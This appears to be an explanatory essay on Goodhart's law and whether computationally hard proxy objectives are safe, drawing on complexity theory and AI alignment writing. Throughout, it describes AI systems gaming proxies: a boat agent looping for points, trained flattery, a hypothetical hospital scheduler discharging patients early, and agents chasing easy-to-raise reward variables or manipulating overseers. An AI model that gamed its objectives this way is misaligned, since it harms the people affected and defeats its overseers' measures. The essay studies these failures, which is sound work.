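# Hard-to-optimise objectives and Goodhart's law: does computational intractability make a proxy safe?

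## Proxy objectives, Goodhart's law and computational hardness

Goodhart's law is the observation, originally from economics, that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. AI safety researchers took it up because engineers build many AI systems by choosing a score and running an automatic search for behaviour that raises it, and the score is almost never what the engineers care about. If the search is strong enough, the score can keep rising while what it was meant to measure gets worse.

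For many scoring rules, finding the best-scoring option would take more computation than any machine we could build could perform. Some people infer that such a score is safer to give a powerful AI system as an objective, because nothing could push the score to the extreme where it no longer matches its purpose. Others think this inference fails. The disagreement is partly about how measures go wrong and partly about what "hard" means.

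### True value and proxy

The *true value*, V, is what the designer of a system, or its principal (the person or group the system acts for), cares about, whether or not anyone can write it down or compute it. The *proxy*, U, is the measure the system optimises in its place.

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The best-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a wiki about aligning AI systems with human intentions, illustrates this with a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%. If the rule fixes one exact way of counting reserves, accountants will arrange the balance sheet to make the figure as high as the law permits, and the figure will then be a poor guide to whether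 the bank is sound.

The standard AI example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. Human players understand the aim as finishing quickly, and ahead of the others if possible. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it, and OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect racing well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

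The lagoon is a *loophole*, an option that scores well on the proxy without delivering the true value. The agent could end up there without finding the highest possible score in CoastRunners, as long as it found a score higher than racing would earn.

A *Goodhart failure* occurs when optimising the proxy stops improving the true value or lowers it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models that learn to collect reward by abstaining, suggests monitoring for such failures during training by computing the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a recent window. The correlation stays near 1 while the reward signal works and drifts to 0 or below as the signal fails.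 This check requires access to the true reward, which an experimenter can arrange but a designer in the field usually cannot.

### Four ways for a proxy to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and the goal behind it.

*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary noise. Suppose that U equals V plus a random error. Choosing options with high U favours both high V and lucky errors, so V will on average fall short of U. If V and the error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, half of any excess in U is on average luck, so an option that scores 4 points above average on U will on average be 2 points above average on V. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which produces a good team, but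 not as good as its height suggests.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. On its own it is fairly harmless. In the bell-curve case a higher U still means a higher expected V, so taking the top scorer remains the best policy. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional effects do not feel like what the original law was about. The objection seems right, since an option can fall short of its score and still be the best choice. Noise becomes dangerous when it has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes what happens when someone selects an ever smaller top fraction of options by proxy score. Selection stays useful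 if the true value has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows relatively heavier, further selection becomes useless and eventually harmful.

*Extremal* failure occurs when high proxy values lie outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Near the ground, altitude is a fair proxy for wind speed. Above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest layer of air, the relationship changes. A statistical model can fail in the same way if its makers left out terms that were tiny in their data but are large elsewhere.

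*Causal* failure occurs when intervening on a proxy breaks its correlation with the goal. Umbrellas correlate with rain, so selecting days with many umbrellas will yield wet days, but carrying more umbrellas won't make it rain. An accurate model doesn't prevent this kind of failure. A developer with an accurate map of wind speeds can build so many windmills in one area that they alter the wind.

*Adversarial* failure needs a second agent with its own aims. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

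Demski and Garrabrant order the four types of Goodhart failure roughly by the optimisation power at which they start to appear: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Regressional failure can occur even in a choice between two options, because noise tends to inflate the score of whichever one wins. Causal failure can come from a single action, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Extremal failure requires a search strong enough to reach unfamiliar options, and it often comes without warning because weak optimisation may show no sign of trouble. Adversaries that arise inside the search require still more power. A sufficiently rich space of options contains some that amount to strategic agents, but only a powerful search will find them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did not expect to capture adversarial effects in their study of language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model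 Overoptimization*, because the models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they advised caution in extrapolating their results. Adversaries outside the search can exploit a proxy even when the people who set it do no searching, as the cobra breeders did with the officials' bounty.

So computational difficulty could at best limit the failures that depend on strong search by the system itself. It does nothing about failures caused by noise in a small set of options, a mistaken causal assumption or a clever outsider gaming the proxy.

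### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for what happens when a large search uses an imperfect proxy. Arbital's article on it starts with an auction in which an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus a random error. No bidder is biased, but the winner has probably bid too much, because the bidder with the largest overestimate wins. The same effect occurs in ordinary choices, where the option that looks best probably does so partly because of an error in its favour. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

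The spread of the errors matters a great deal here. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their worth typically err by $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and their estimates typically err by $100. Even if every estimate is unbiased, an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five bad actions will usually have a higher estimate than all the good ones.

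Goodhart's curse is this effect applied to the gap between U and V. An optimiser searching for high U tends to end up where U overstates V, because U is unusually high there. This happens even though the optimiser is not searching for mistakes in the definition of U. A more powerful optimiser searches more options, so it can reach smaller flaws.

One natural remedy is to have the AI system treat U as a provisional estimate of V that improves with evidence. Arbital replies that the designers must still give the estimate some formal target, T, to converge on, and the curse then applies to the gap between T and V. Suppose that T defines human values by reference to human brains. An early system has little information about brains, so it treats a spoken warning as evidence about T and heeds it. A later system scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty and finds that T is highest when people receive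 heroin. Shouts of "stop!" then give it no new information. T was wrong from the start, but the early system's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the error.

The curse does not affect every proxy. The article concedes that nobody had yet set out its exact conditions convincingly, and the bell-curve case above is an exception. In another of its examples, a system maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. The most smiles come from covering everything in molecular smiley faces, with no happiness at all. Yet a world of truly happy people would also contain more smiles than usual, though only a minute fraction of the possible number. U therefore has many peaks, including one near the best V and a far higher one at a terrible outcome. A search too weak to reach the highest peak might stop at the good one, or at another that nobody had in mind.

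### What "hard" can mean

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem, such as finding the highest peak, grows with the problem's size.

GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) uses the example of deciding whether a route can visit every stop exactly once on a map with six stops and eight connections. A computer can quickly check a proposed route by following it and ticking off the stops. Finding one by brute force means trying up to 720 orders, which is easy for a computer, but with 30 stops the number of orders is about 2.7 × 10³². *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as n² or n³. Theorists call such methods efficient. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check efficiently.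 The route problem is in NP because the route itself is the evidence. It is also *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. The question has been open since 1971, and most researchers believe the two differ (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his own confidence at 96% in November (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). NP-hardness therefore rules out an efficient method for solving every instance of a problem only if P differs from NP.

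A proxy can be hard in different ways. It is *hard to evaluate* if computing the score of a given option is infeasible. One example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant, which differs only in putting a minus sign before some of the products, is quick to compute even for big tables. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As Aaronson explains, any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes it must grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the table. The theorem covers only that kind of circuit, and P versus NP remains open. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps for n rows. If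 a system's score were the permanent of a table with thousands of rows, neither the system nor its overseers could in general compute an option's exact score.

A proxy is *hard to maximise* if finding the best-scoring option is infeasible, even if each option is easy to score. Suppose a manager wants to split the staff into two teams to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. It is easy to count the separated pairs in a given split, but there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100 people, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

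An objective is *hard to approximate* if even getting within a stated fraction of the best score is infeasible. The manager can get fairly close to the best score. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the quarrelling pairs on average, and a cleverer method guarantees about 88% of the best possible number. Guaranteeing appreciably more is NP-hard, which follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, proved by OpenAI in October 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies similar limits for many optimisation problems. A proxy's maximum can therefore be infeasible to reach even when a score not far below it is easy to achieve.

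NP-hardness is a form of *worst-case hardness*: every efficient method fails on some instances. *Average-case hardness* is a stronger property: every efficient method fails on most instances drawn from a stated distribution. For example, finding a factor of a whole number is easy half the time, because half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2. RSA encryption uses products of two large random primes and assumes that nearly all of them are hard to factor, since a code that an attacker can break for most keys is worthless. A proof of NP-hardness does not establish average-case hardness. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow recalls that NP-hardness was once a reason to give up on a problem, and observes that good tools now often solve or closely approximate many of the instances that arise in practice.

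People also call a problem hard when nobody has solved it yet, but that is a fact about the solvers and their tools, not a complexity result. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis, which bears on the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of it in November 2026, in 17.4 million lines of machine-checked code. The 167 years it stayed open were not evidence of intractability in the technical sense, because complexity classes sort families of problems whose instances grow without limit, and the hypothesis is a single question with a fixed answer.

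Unproved assumptions about hardness deserve the same caution. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) describes for general readers in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that the worst-case time for this problem grows exponentially. Theorists derived many other lower bounds from it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. This does not undermine NP-hardness, because a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential and still faster than every polynomial. The refutation also has little practical effect. OpenAI had announced its own refutation, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that its algorithm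 amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Theorems about growth rates, whether they show that a problem is hard or easy, may not describe any instance that a real computer will face.

### Bounded optimisers and optimisation pressure

A *bounded optimiser* is an agent or search process with limited computing power, time or data. Every real optimiser is bounded, though much of decision theory assumes an agent can score every action and choose the best. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is not even computable. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such models with an agent that is part of its environment, and so too small to represent it accurately and in detail.

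These computational limits can restrain Goodhart failure, but they also make it harder to correct. The standard remedy for regressional disappointment is to replace the raw score with a Bayesian estimate, which discounts high scores according to how noisy they are. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such estimates are very often intractable in the cases that matter.

The simplest bounded optimiser is best-of-n sampling: draw n options from some default source, score each one and keep the winner. A larger n means more *optimisation pressure*, which is how far a search moves behaviour away from a default towards high proxy scores. Researchers often measure it by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard gauge of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the default picks option x with probability Q(x), and the optimised system picks it with probability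 P(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all the options. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a system answers questions either plainly or with flattery. By default it does each half the time, and flattery scores higher on the proxy. After some training it flatters 90% of the time. The divergence from the default is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. No change would give 0, and constant flattery would give ln 2, about 0.69. The divergence is large when a system reliably does something it rarely did by default. If the system had originally flattered in only one answer in a thousand, constant flattery would give ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

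*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives ln n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the divergence for best-of-n sampling. That is about 0.19 nats for two samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 8.2 for ten thousand, so optimisation pressure grows slowly with the number of samples. Training can move a system much further, and engineers often limit this movement with a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which a learned reward model is the proxy for human preference and a KL penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

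KL divergence measures how far behaviour has moved from a default, but not how much computation the move took or whether it did any harm. If the default already exploits a loophole in one of every twenty choices, a system that always exploits it has a KL divergence from the default of only ln 20, or about 3 nats. A system can also spend a year optimising a proxy that is hard to maximise and end up far from its default while still scoring well below the maximum, so the difficulty of reaching the maximum does not limit optimisation pressure.

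If no bounded optimiser can fully maximise the proxy, intractability might prevent Goodhart failure by stopping the search while U and V still rise together. It might only delay the failure until someone finds a better algorithm or a bigger computer. It might also change the kind of failure, if the search falls short of the maximum and settles on an easier loophole that the designers did not think to rule out because they were focused on the extreme case.

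## The case that a hard objective is a safe one

The hope that intractability will stop a search before it does harm comes in three versions, which are easy to confuse. The first is that so many problems are intractable that there is a limit to what any system could do, however clever. The second is that if no agent can maximise a particular objective, such as human happiness, no agent can push it to a dangerous extreme. The third is that if gaming a measure takes more computation than anyone has, a system that seeks a high score can do no better than behave as intended.

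### Hard problems as a limit on every intelligence

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Keith Adams defends the broadest version of this case. He co-founded the paper's publisher, the venture capital firm Pebblebed, so he has a commercial interest in how governments treat the technology industry. Adams argues that nobody can prove theorems about what intelligence can achieve, because the word has no technical definition. Hardness does have a technical definition, and results about it apply to every possible method on any kind of machine that engineers know how to build. Examples of hard problems include planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities and choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.

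Adams draws two conclusions. Engineers who want to put obstacles around AI systems should build them out of such problems, as cryptographers do. And even if nobody builds any, AI systems will keep running into hard problems, just as people do. He describes these problems as material for "boxes that no intelligence can escape". As an argument about AI risk, this comes to something like the following:

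1. If P differs from NP, no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, whoever uses it.
2. To gain great power, an AI system would have to solve NP-hard problems.
3. So no AI system, however intelligent, could gain great power.

Most of the essay supports the first premise. Adams concedes that he has not worked out how to apply the method of cryptography to AI safety, and he gives no example of a dangerous plan that requires solving an NP-hard problem. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the system would need to solve the hardest instances exactly.

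By February 2015, contributors to the online forum LessWrong had tried to supply the second premise while discussing a post called *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*. One suggested that a superintelligent system would be unlikely to gain a strategic advantage if many important problems, including some in economics, could not be solved in a realistic time. Another argued that a system trying to improve its own design would run into NP-hard problems in memory management, circuit design and protein folding, but admitted that these might be manageable at the sizes that matter and that a nearly optimal solution might be good enough.

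Protein folding turned out to be a poor example. It is NP-hard in simplified mathematical models, but AlphaFold 2, an AI system that Gwern Branwen mentions in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, accurately predicts the shapes of many natural proteins.

Gwern's essay is the standard reply to this version. As Gwern summarises it, the sceptic argues that most tasks that matter are hard, and that hard tasks are feasible only at small sizes. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gains only slightly more from them, and ends up with only a small long-run advantage. Gwern thinks every step of this argument is doubtful or false.

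Computers have found the shortest round trip through as many as 85,900 cities. For a world map of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a tour by 2007 that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An agent can also make a problem easier by changing it. A warehouse robot may steer less well than a human worker, so engineers mark the floor with lines or barcodes so that the robot can always determine its position.

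Gwern adds that better code, specialised chips and more spending allow one agent to handle much larger problems than another. This seems the weakest of the replies. If the time to solve a problem grows as n², a million times more computing power allows instances a thousand times larger. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same increase adds only about 20 to n, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The sceptic is therefore right that the best-equipped agent can solve only slightly larger instances of a problem that really is exponential.

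But getting slightly further on a hard problem can make a large difference. Neither people nor computers can solve chess, yet the best program of 2016 was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882. With that gap, the program should take about 94% of the points. If it had a 94% chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson making a similar point, that robots out to defeat humanity wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems, only to have better rules of thumb than ours.

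Gwern grants that complexity theory shows that no agent is omnipotent. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* defends a claim of about that strength. Language models do reasonably well on hard problems by using rules of thumb, and they improve when they use more computation on thinking, but users can double the computation only so many times before they run out of money. This limits the models' capability, but it gives no reason to prefer a hard proxy to an easy one. A system also needn't be very capable to exploit a proxy, since the agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners could do little except steer a boat.

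### An objective that nobody can maximise

Perhaps a hard objective could restrain even a very capable agent. That argument runs:

1. Maximising human happiness, or some other broad objective, is intractable, and so is getting close to the maximum.
2. So no bounded optimiser will get close to the maximum.
3. Pursuing the objective is dangerous only close to the maximum.
4. So it is safe to give the objective to a bounded optimiser.

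The best-known source of the first premise is the same LessWrong discussion. The pseudonymous contributor 27chaos, who disclaimed any expertise in complexity theory, started it after reading about the Unique Games Conjecture in the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* (2011). The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which the points of a network must be coloured from a fixed set of colours. Each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the rules outwards. The puzzle becomes hard when every colouring breaks some of the rules. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell networks in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from networks in which none obeys more than 1%.

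Matter and energy are finite and human values conflict, so even a very powerful AI system could not satisfy those values completely. From this, 27chaos inferred that maximising human happiness is essentially the colouring puzzle, and probably a hard version of it.

27chaos's post presents intractability as an obstacle to "friendly AI", an older term for AI that reliably acts in people's interests. If the best outcomes are out of reach and rules of thumb are unreliable, a well-meant system may settle on a bad outcome, and people may be unable to tell. 27chaos thought that LessWrong's readers were used to imagining spectacular failures, such as a system that produces a carpet of smiling flesh, and had neglected failures that are less obvious but still awful. The third premise assumes that these less obvious failures won't happen, but anyone who uses the first premise to argue for safety needs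 to explain why they wouldn't.

The conjecture was open at the time, and one commenter weakly leaned towards it being false. OpenAI's proof has since settled it, but hasn't shown that happiness resembles the colouring puzzle. A critic saw no reason to believe that satisfying human values is among the problems the conjecture covers, or to expect a worst case, since nobody had chosen human values to be hard to satisfy. 27chaos largely agreed, but asked why anyone should expect an easy case either. Another participant argued that physics is local, so real problems have structure that a solver can exploit. The reply was that planning a round trip also looks local, and that hard instances of such problems do occur in circuit and chip design. The exchange could hardly have gone further, because nobody has defined human happiness as a formal problem whose hardness a theorist could assess.

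Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected more directly in the discussion under her post *Computation complexity of AGI design*. She argued that maximising human happiness can't be intractable in the sense that matters, because people already maximise human values, or at least do so to an extent that would be impressive in an AI system. Their success shows that agents can pursue an objective effectively without solving it exactly, though it doesn't refute a claim about exact maximisation. The hardness of the exact problem is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent will get.

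27chaos had already answered a similar point by saying that people don't really optimise. They pile one "good enough" standard on another, with motives shaped by a very long period of evolution, and a new AI system would start with no such standards. That may be why people cope, but a system that learns from human behaviour could acquire many of the same shortcuts and apply them to a flawed proxy as readily as to a good one.

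Kosoy herself conjectured that the hard problem is finding the program for an artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle a very wide range of problems. She thought this search would take time exponential in the program's length, but that the program would run efficiently once found. The difficulty might therefore delay powerful AI, but it would not restrain it once built. Kosoy expected that superhuman intelligence would require reverse-engineering the human brain, and she accepted in the comments that human-level AI might be feasible even if the general problem is exponential. Companies have since trained models that prove theorems which had defeated specialists for decades, without reverse-engineering the brain, so her conjecture now gives little reason to expect even a delay.

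Only the second step of this version remains. A bounded optimiser probably won't reach the most extreme outcome that a hard objective permits, but it could still cause harm if less extreme outcomes are also harmful.

### A measure that nobody can game

A designer might instead try to make only the cheating hard. Suppose every loophole in a proxy takes an infeasible amount of computation to find, while the intended behaviour is feasible and scores well. If the system picks the highest-scoring behaviour it can find, it will pick the intended behaviour or something equally good. Voting theorists have explored the same idea as a defence against manipulated elections.

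This is the most promising of the three versions because it makes only cheating hard. An objective that is hard to maximise may block good options as well as bad ones, in which case the system is of little use. In encryption, reading a message is easy with the key and infeasible without it. A measure with the same asymmetry would allow high scores through honest work but not through cheating.

A commenter in the 2015 discussion came close to this position, arguing that people should worry less about superintelligent AI if predicting human desires is computationally infeasible, because the AI couldn't then become radically effective at manipulating them. If prediction is feasible, the commenter argued, people should be able to write a program that specifies constraints they would be happy with in retrospect. The commenter thought it would take unusually bad luck for an AI system to be able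 to manipulate people efficiently while people remained unable to write such a program.

It might not take much bad luck for manipulating people to be easier than specifying what they want. A manipulator needs only one approach that works on one person once, whereas a specification has to hold up in every situation the system might create. Swindlers succeed without any general theory of human desire. An AI system could also learn to predict people before anyone had learnt to write the specification.

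*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* gives a further reason for doubt: the best way of seeming good may rule out being good. It describes two superintelligences. One looks after people who are independently happy and does not compel them. The other controls human-like puppets and can make them appear to feel anything. If observers judge by appearances, the second has the advantage, because it can stage whatever they find most convincing, while people who are really happy don't constantly show it. The honest option has more constraints, which usually make a high score harder to reach. Researchers on informed oversight, the problem of judging the work of a system that may know more than its judge, face this kind of asymmetry.

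So this version of the argument supports only a conditional claim, that a measure is safe for as long as every loophole in it is harder to find than good behaviour. No general result about NP-hardness shows that any particular measure meets this condition.

### Four conditions for a sound argument

Suppose a system's proxy is NP-hard to maximise. Let s be the highest score the system can reach with its computing power, and let d be the lowest score at which an option it might choose does serious harm. The system is safe if s is below d. NP-hardness is a worst-case property and establishes much less than this, so an argument from NP-hardness to safety needs four further conditions.

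The instances that the system meets must be hard. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results in complexity theory mainly describe how fully general, deterministic methods behave in the limit, whereas an agent in the world has particular problems to solve. Gwern cites automated planners that turn a planning task into a satisfiability problem. A solver handled one such problem, with 926,857 variables and 11.3 million clauses, within the time allowed, even though satisfiability is the classic NP-complete problem. A designer who relies on hardness needs evidence that the system's own tasks are not also solvable in practice.

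*Even a dangerous approximation must be hard.* The maximum may be out of reach while d is not. For example, suppose every corridor in a building needs a guard on at least one end, and the aim is to use as few guards as possible. A simple method is to find a corridor with no guard at either end, put one at each end, and repeat until every corridor has a guard. The chosen corridors share no ends, so any solution needs at least one separate guard for each of them, and the method never uses more than twice the minimum. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee appreciably better than twice the minimum unless P equals NP. Before OpenAI proved the conjecture, the limit that commenters could cite without it was about 1.3 times the minimum.

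That is a much stronger hardness result than 27chaos's readers had, and it still leaves a method that anyone can carry out by hand. The theorem gives no protection if harm begins at three times the minimum, and if harm begins at one and a half times, it might help only on the worst instances. The colouring puzzle is harder to approximate. With enough colours, no efficient method can be sure of satisfying even 1% of the rules in networks where 99% are satisfiable. A proxy with that structure would meet this condition about as well as any proxy could, but in the worst case a system pursuing it might also achieve almost nothing of value. A useful proxy has to become hard to optimise somewhere between the score at which the system becomes helpful and the score at which it becomes harmful.

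There must also be no easier loophole that raises the score. A hardness theorem applies to a formal problem with a fixed set of moves, and an agent in the world usually has others. The manager who wants to separate quarrelling staff faces an NP-hard problem only if the quarrels are fixed and the only choice is who joins which team. An AI system told to maximise the number of separated pairs could edit the list of quarrels, or start new quarrels between people already on different teams. Both would raise the count without solving the original problem, and the theorem doesn't cover either.

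Finally, the hardness has to outlast growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. On a truly exponential problem, growth in computing power is the smaller worry, for the reason given above. Algorithms are harder to predict. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. Among other lower bounds, it implied that no method could find k people who all know one another in a network of n people in much less than about nᵏ steps, apart from a factor that depends only on k. The hypothesis stood for 27 years before the AI refutations. Other theorists soon posted simpler ones, and according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), one was available a month later.

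The new satisfiability algorithm is useless at any size a computer could store, so a proxy that depended on the hypothesis would be no easier to maximise in practice today, but its designer would have lost the theoretical reason for expecting it to stay hard. Other bounds improved in the same season. Among OpenAI's October results, Aaronson lists a method for multiplying n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from a previous record of about n^2.37. For tables with a thousand rows, that is a modest gain of roughly a factor of two, ignoring constant factors. It matters more for this argument that AI systems found these algorithms, because a system held back only by the difficulty of its objective might find a better algorithm for optimising that objective too.

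## The case that a bounded optimiser pursues something easier instead

An agent that cannot maximise its objective still has to choose what to do. Usually it works on a substitute that it can improve, such as a subgoal or a rough estimate of its progress. The main objection to relying on hardness is that the agent can then over-optimise the substitute, which is the failure that hardness was supposed to prevent for the original objective. Agents and designers pick substitutes that are easy to optimise, so a theorem showing that the original objective is hard to maximise gives no protection here.

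### Where the substitution happens

Designers often substitute an easier objective before the system runs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that many real tasks are too complex to capture fully in a hand-written reward, and that engineers increasingly have the system learn a reward from human or automated feedback instead. In practice, the complexity of what people want leads engineers to give the machine a simpler objective, which it then optimises. That complexity might have been a safeguard if the machine had to optimise what people want directly.

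An agent can also replace a hard objective with an easier one itself. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and rates the resulting positions by rules of thumb, such as the value of the remaining pieces. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to schedule staff, beds and operations so that patients gain as many years of healthy life as possible. Scheduling problems of this kind are generally NP-hard, and the results take years to arrive. A system with one day to produce a schedule might instead maximise the number of patients discharged each week, which in past records rose when treatment went well. It could raise that number by sending people home too early. Maximising this easier measure would then harm patients, even though the hospital's objective was close to the true value and very hard to maximise.

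Pursuing an easier objective affects whether s, the system's highest reachable score, is below d, the score at which serious harm begins. The value of d depends on which options the system might choose, and therefore on what guides its search. A search guided by discharges would select a schedule full of early discharges, which a search guided by healthy years would reject because it scores badly on healthy years. So d is lower than the designer thought, and the difficulty of reaching high scores no longer helps.

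If the official objective is easy to evaluate, the agent can limit the damage by scoring each finished plan and rejecting any that does worse than current practice. A chess program gets this check at the end of every game, but the hospital's system would have to wait years for it. Even a quick check would not stop an agent from cheating to raise the official score, or from gathering resources that would help with almost any objective.

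### Why effort goes to the easier function

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a more exact account of how effort drifts towards what is easy. He starts with a robot that can stand on any of three squares in a row. One of the two outer squares gives a point per turn, but the robot does not know which and cannot find out. If it assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left square and 49.9% to the right, its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever.

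Armstrong argues that this is not a Goodhart failure, even though a difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the right-hand square irrelevant. Someone who cares only about the right-hand square, and does not yet know which side the robot will favour, should endorse the policy in advance because it gives them an even chance of a point on every turn. A robot that shuttled back and forth would spend half its turns in the middle, where it earns no points for anyone.

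The things people might want are not equally easy to provide. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two functions describes what its principal values. The hard function requires people to have flourishing lives. The agent gives it a probability of 0.6 and could raise its value from 0 to 1 by devoting all its effort to it. The easy function is the value of a variable labelled "people have flourishing lives". The agent gives it a probability of 0.4, and the same effort would raise its value from 0 to 10. The expected gain is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from working on the hard function and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from working on the easy one. Splitting the effort equally would yield 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. The agent therefore puts all its effort into the easy function, although it thinks the hard one is more likely to be right.

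The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the agent gives the true function a probability of one half and divides the rest among 99 others, about 0.005 each. If the true function can reach 1 and one of the others can reach 1,000, the expected gain from working on that other function is about 5, ten times the expected gain from working on the true one. The agent then works on a function that it is 99.5% sure is wrong. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse, the overbidding in auctions described earlier. Here the agent puts its effort into whichever function is easiest to raise, as long as that function is not too improbable.

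For this to happen, the true function only has to be harder to raise than some rival; it need not be NP-hard. This makes the argument apply more widely than one based on complexity theory, but it also limits what we can conclude from it about hard objectives. Armstrong's agent is uncertain about its goal. An agent certain of a single hard objective would have no rival functions to pursue, and would go wrong only through its own shortcuts, as the hospital's system did.

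### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Armstrong proposes putting the functions on a common scale. If the agent divides each by the highest value it can attain, both run from 0 to 1 and the expected gains become 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent now works on the hard function. Armstrong concedes that every standard rescaling method introduces small distortions, but says that any of them removes this problem entirely.

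That seems too optimistic for a bounded agent, because the attainable maximum of a hard function is hard to find. Suppose the hard function could in theory reach 1, but the agent's methods can only raise it to 0.1. Dividing by the theoretical maximum gives expected gains of 0.06 for the hard function and 0.4 for the easy one, so the agent again favours the easy one. Dividing by what this agent can attain would restore the right order, but the agent may not know that figure until it has tried. This method would also count a tiny improvement in a function the agent can barely move as a complete success.

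Putting rewards on a common scale may not stop a model from pursuing the easier one, even when the maximum of each is known. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained language models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Both rewards were either 0 or 1, so they already shared a scale. Yet a small model learnt to earn the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many responses ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

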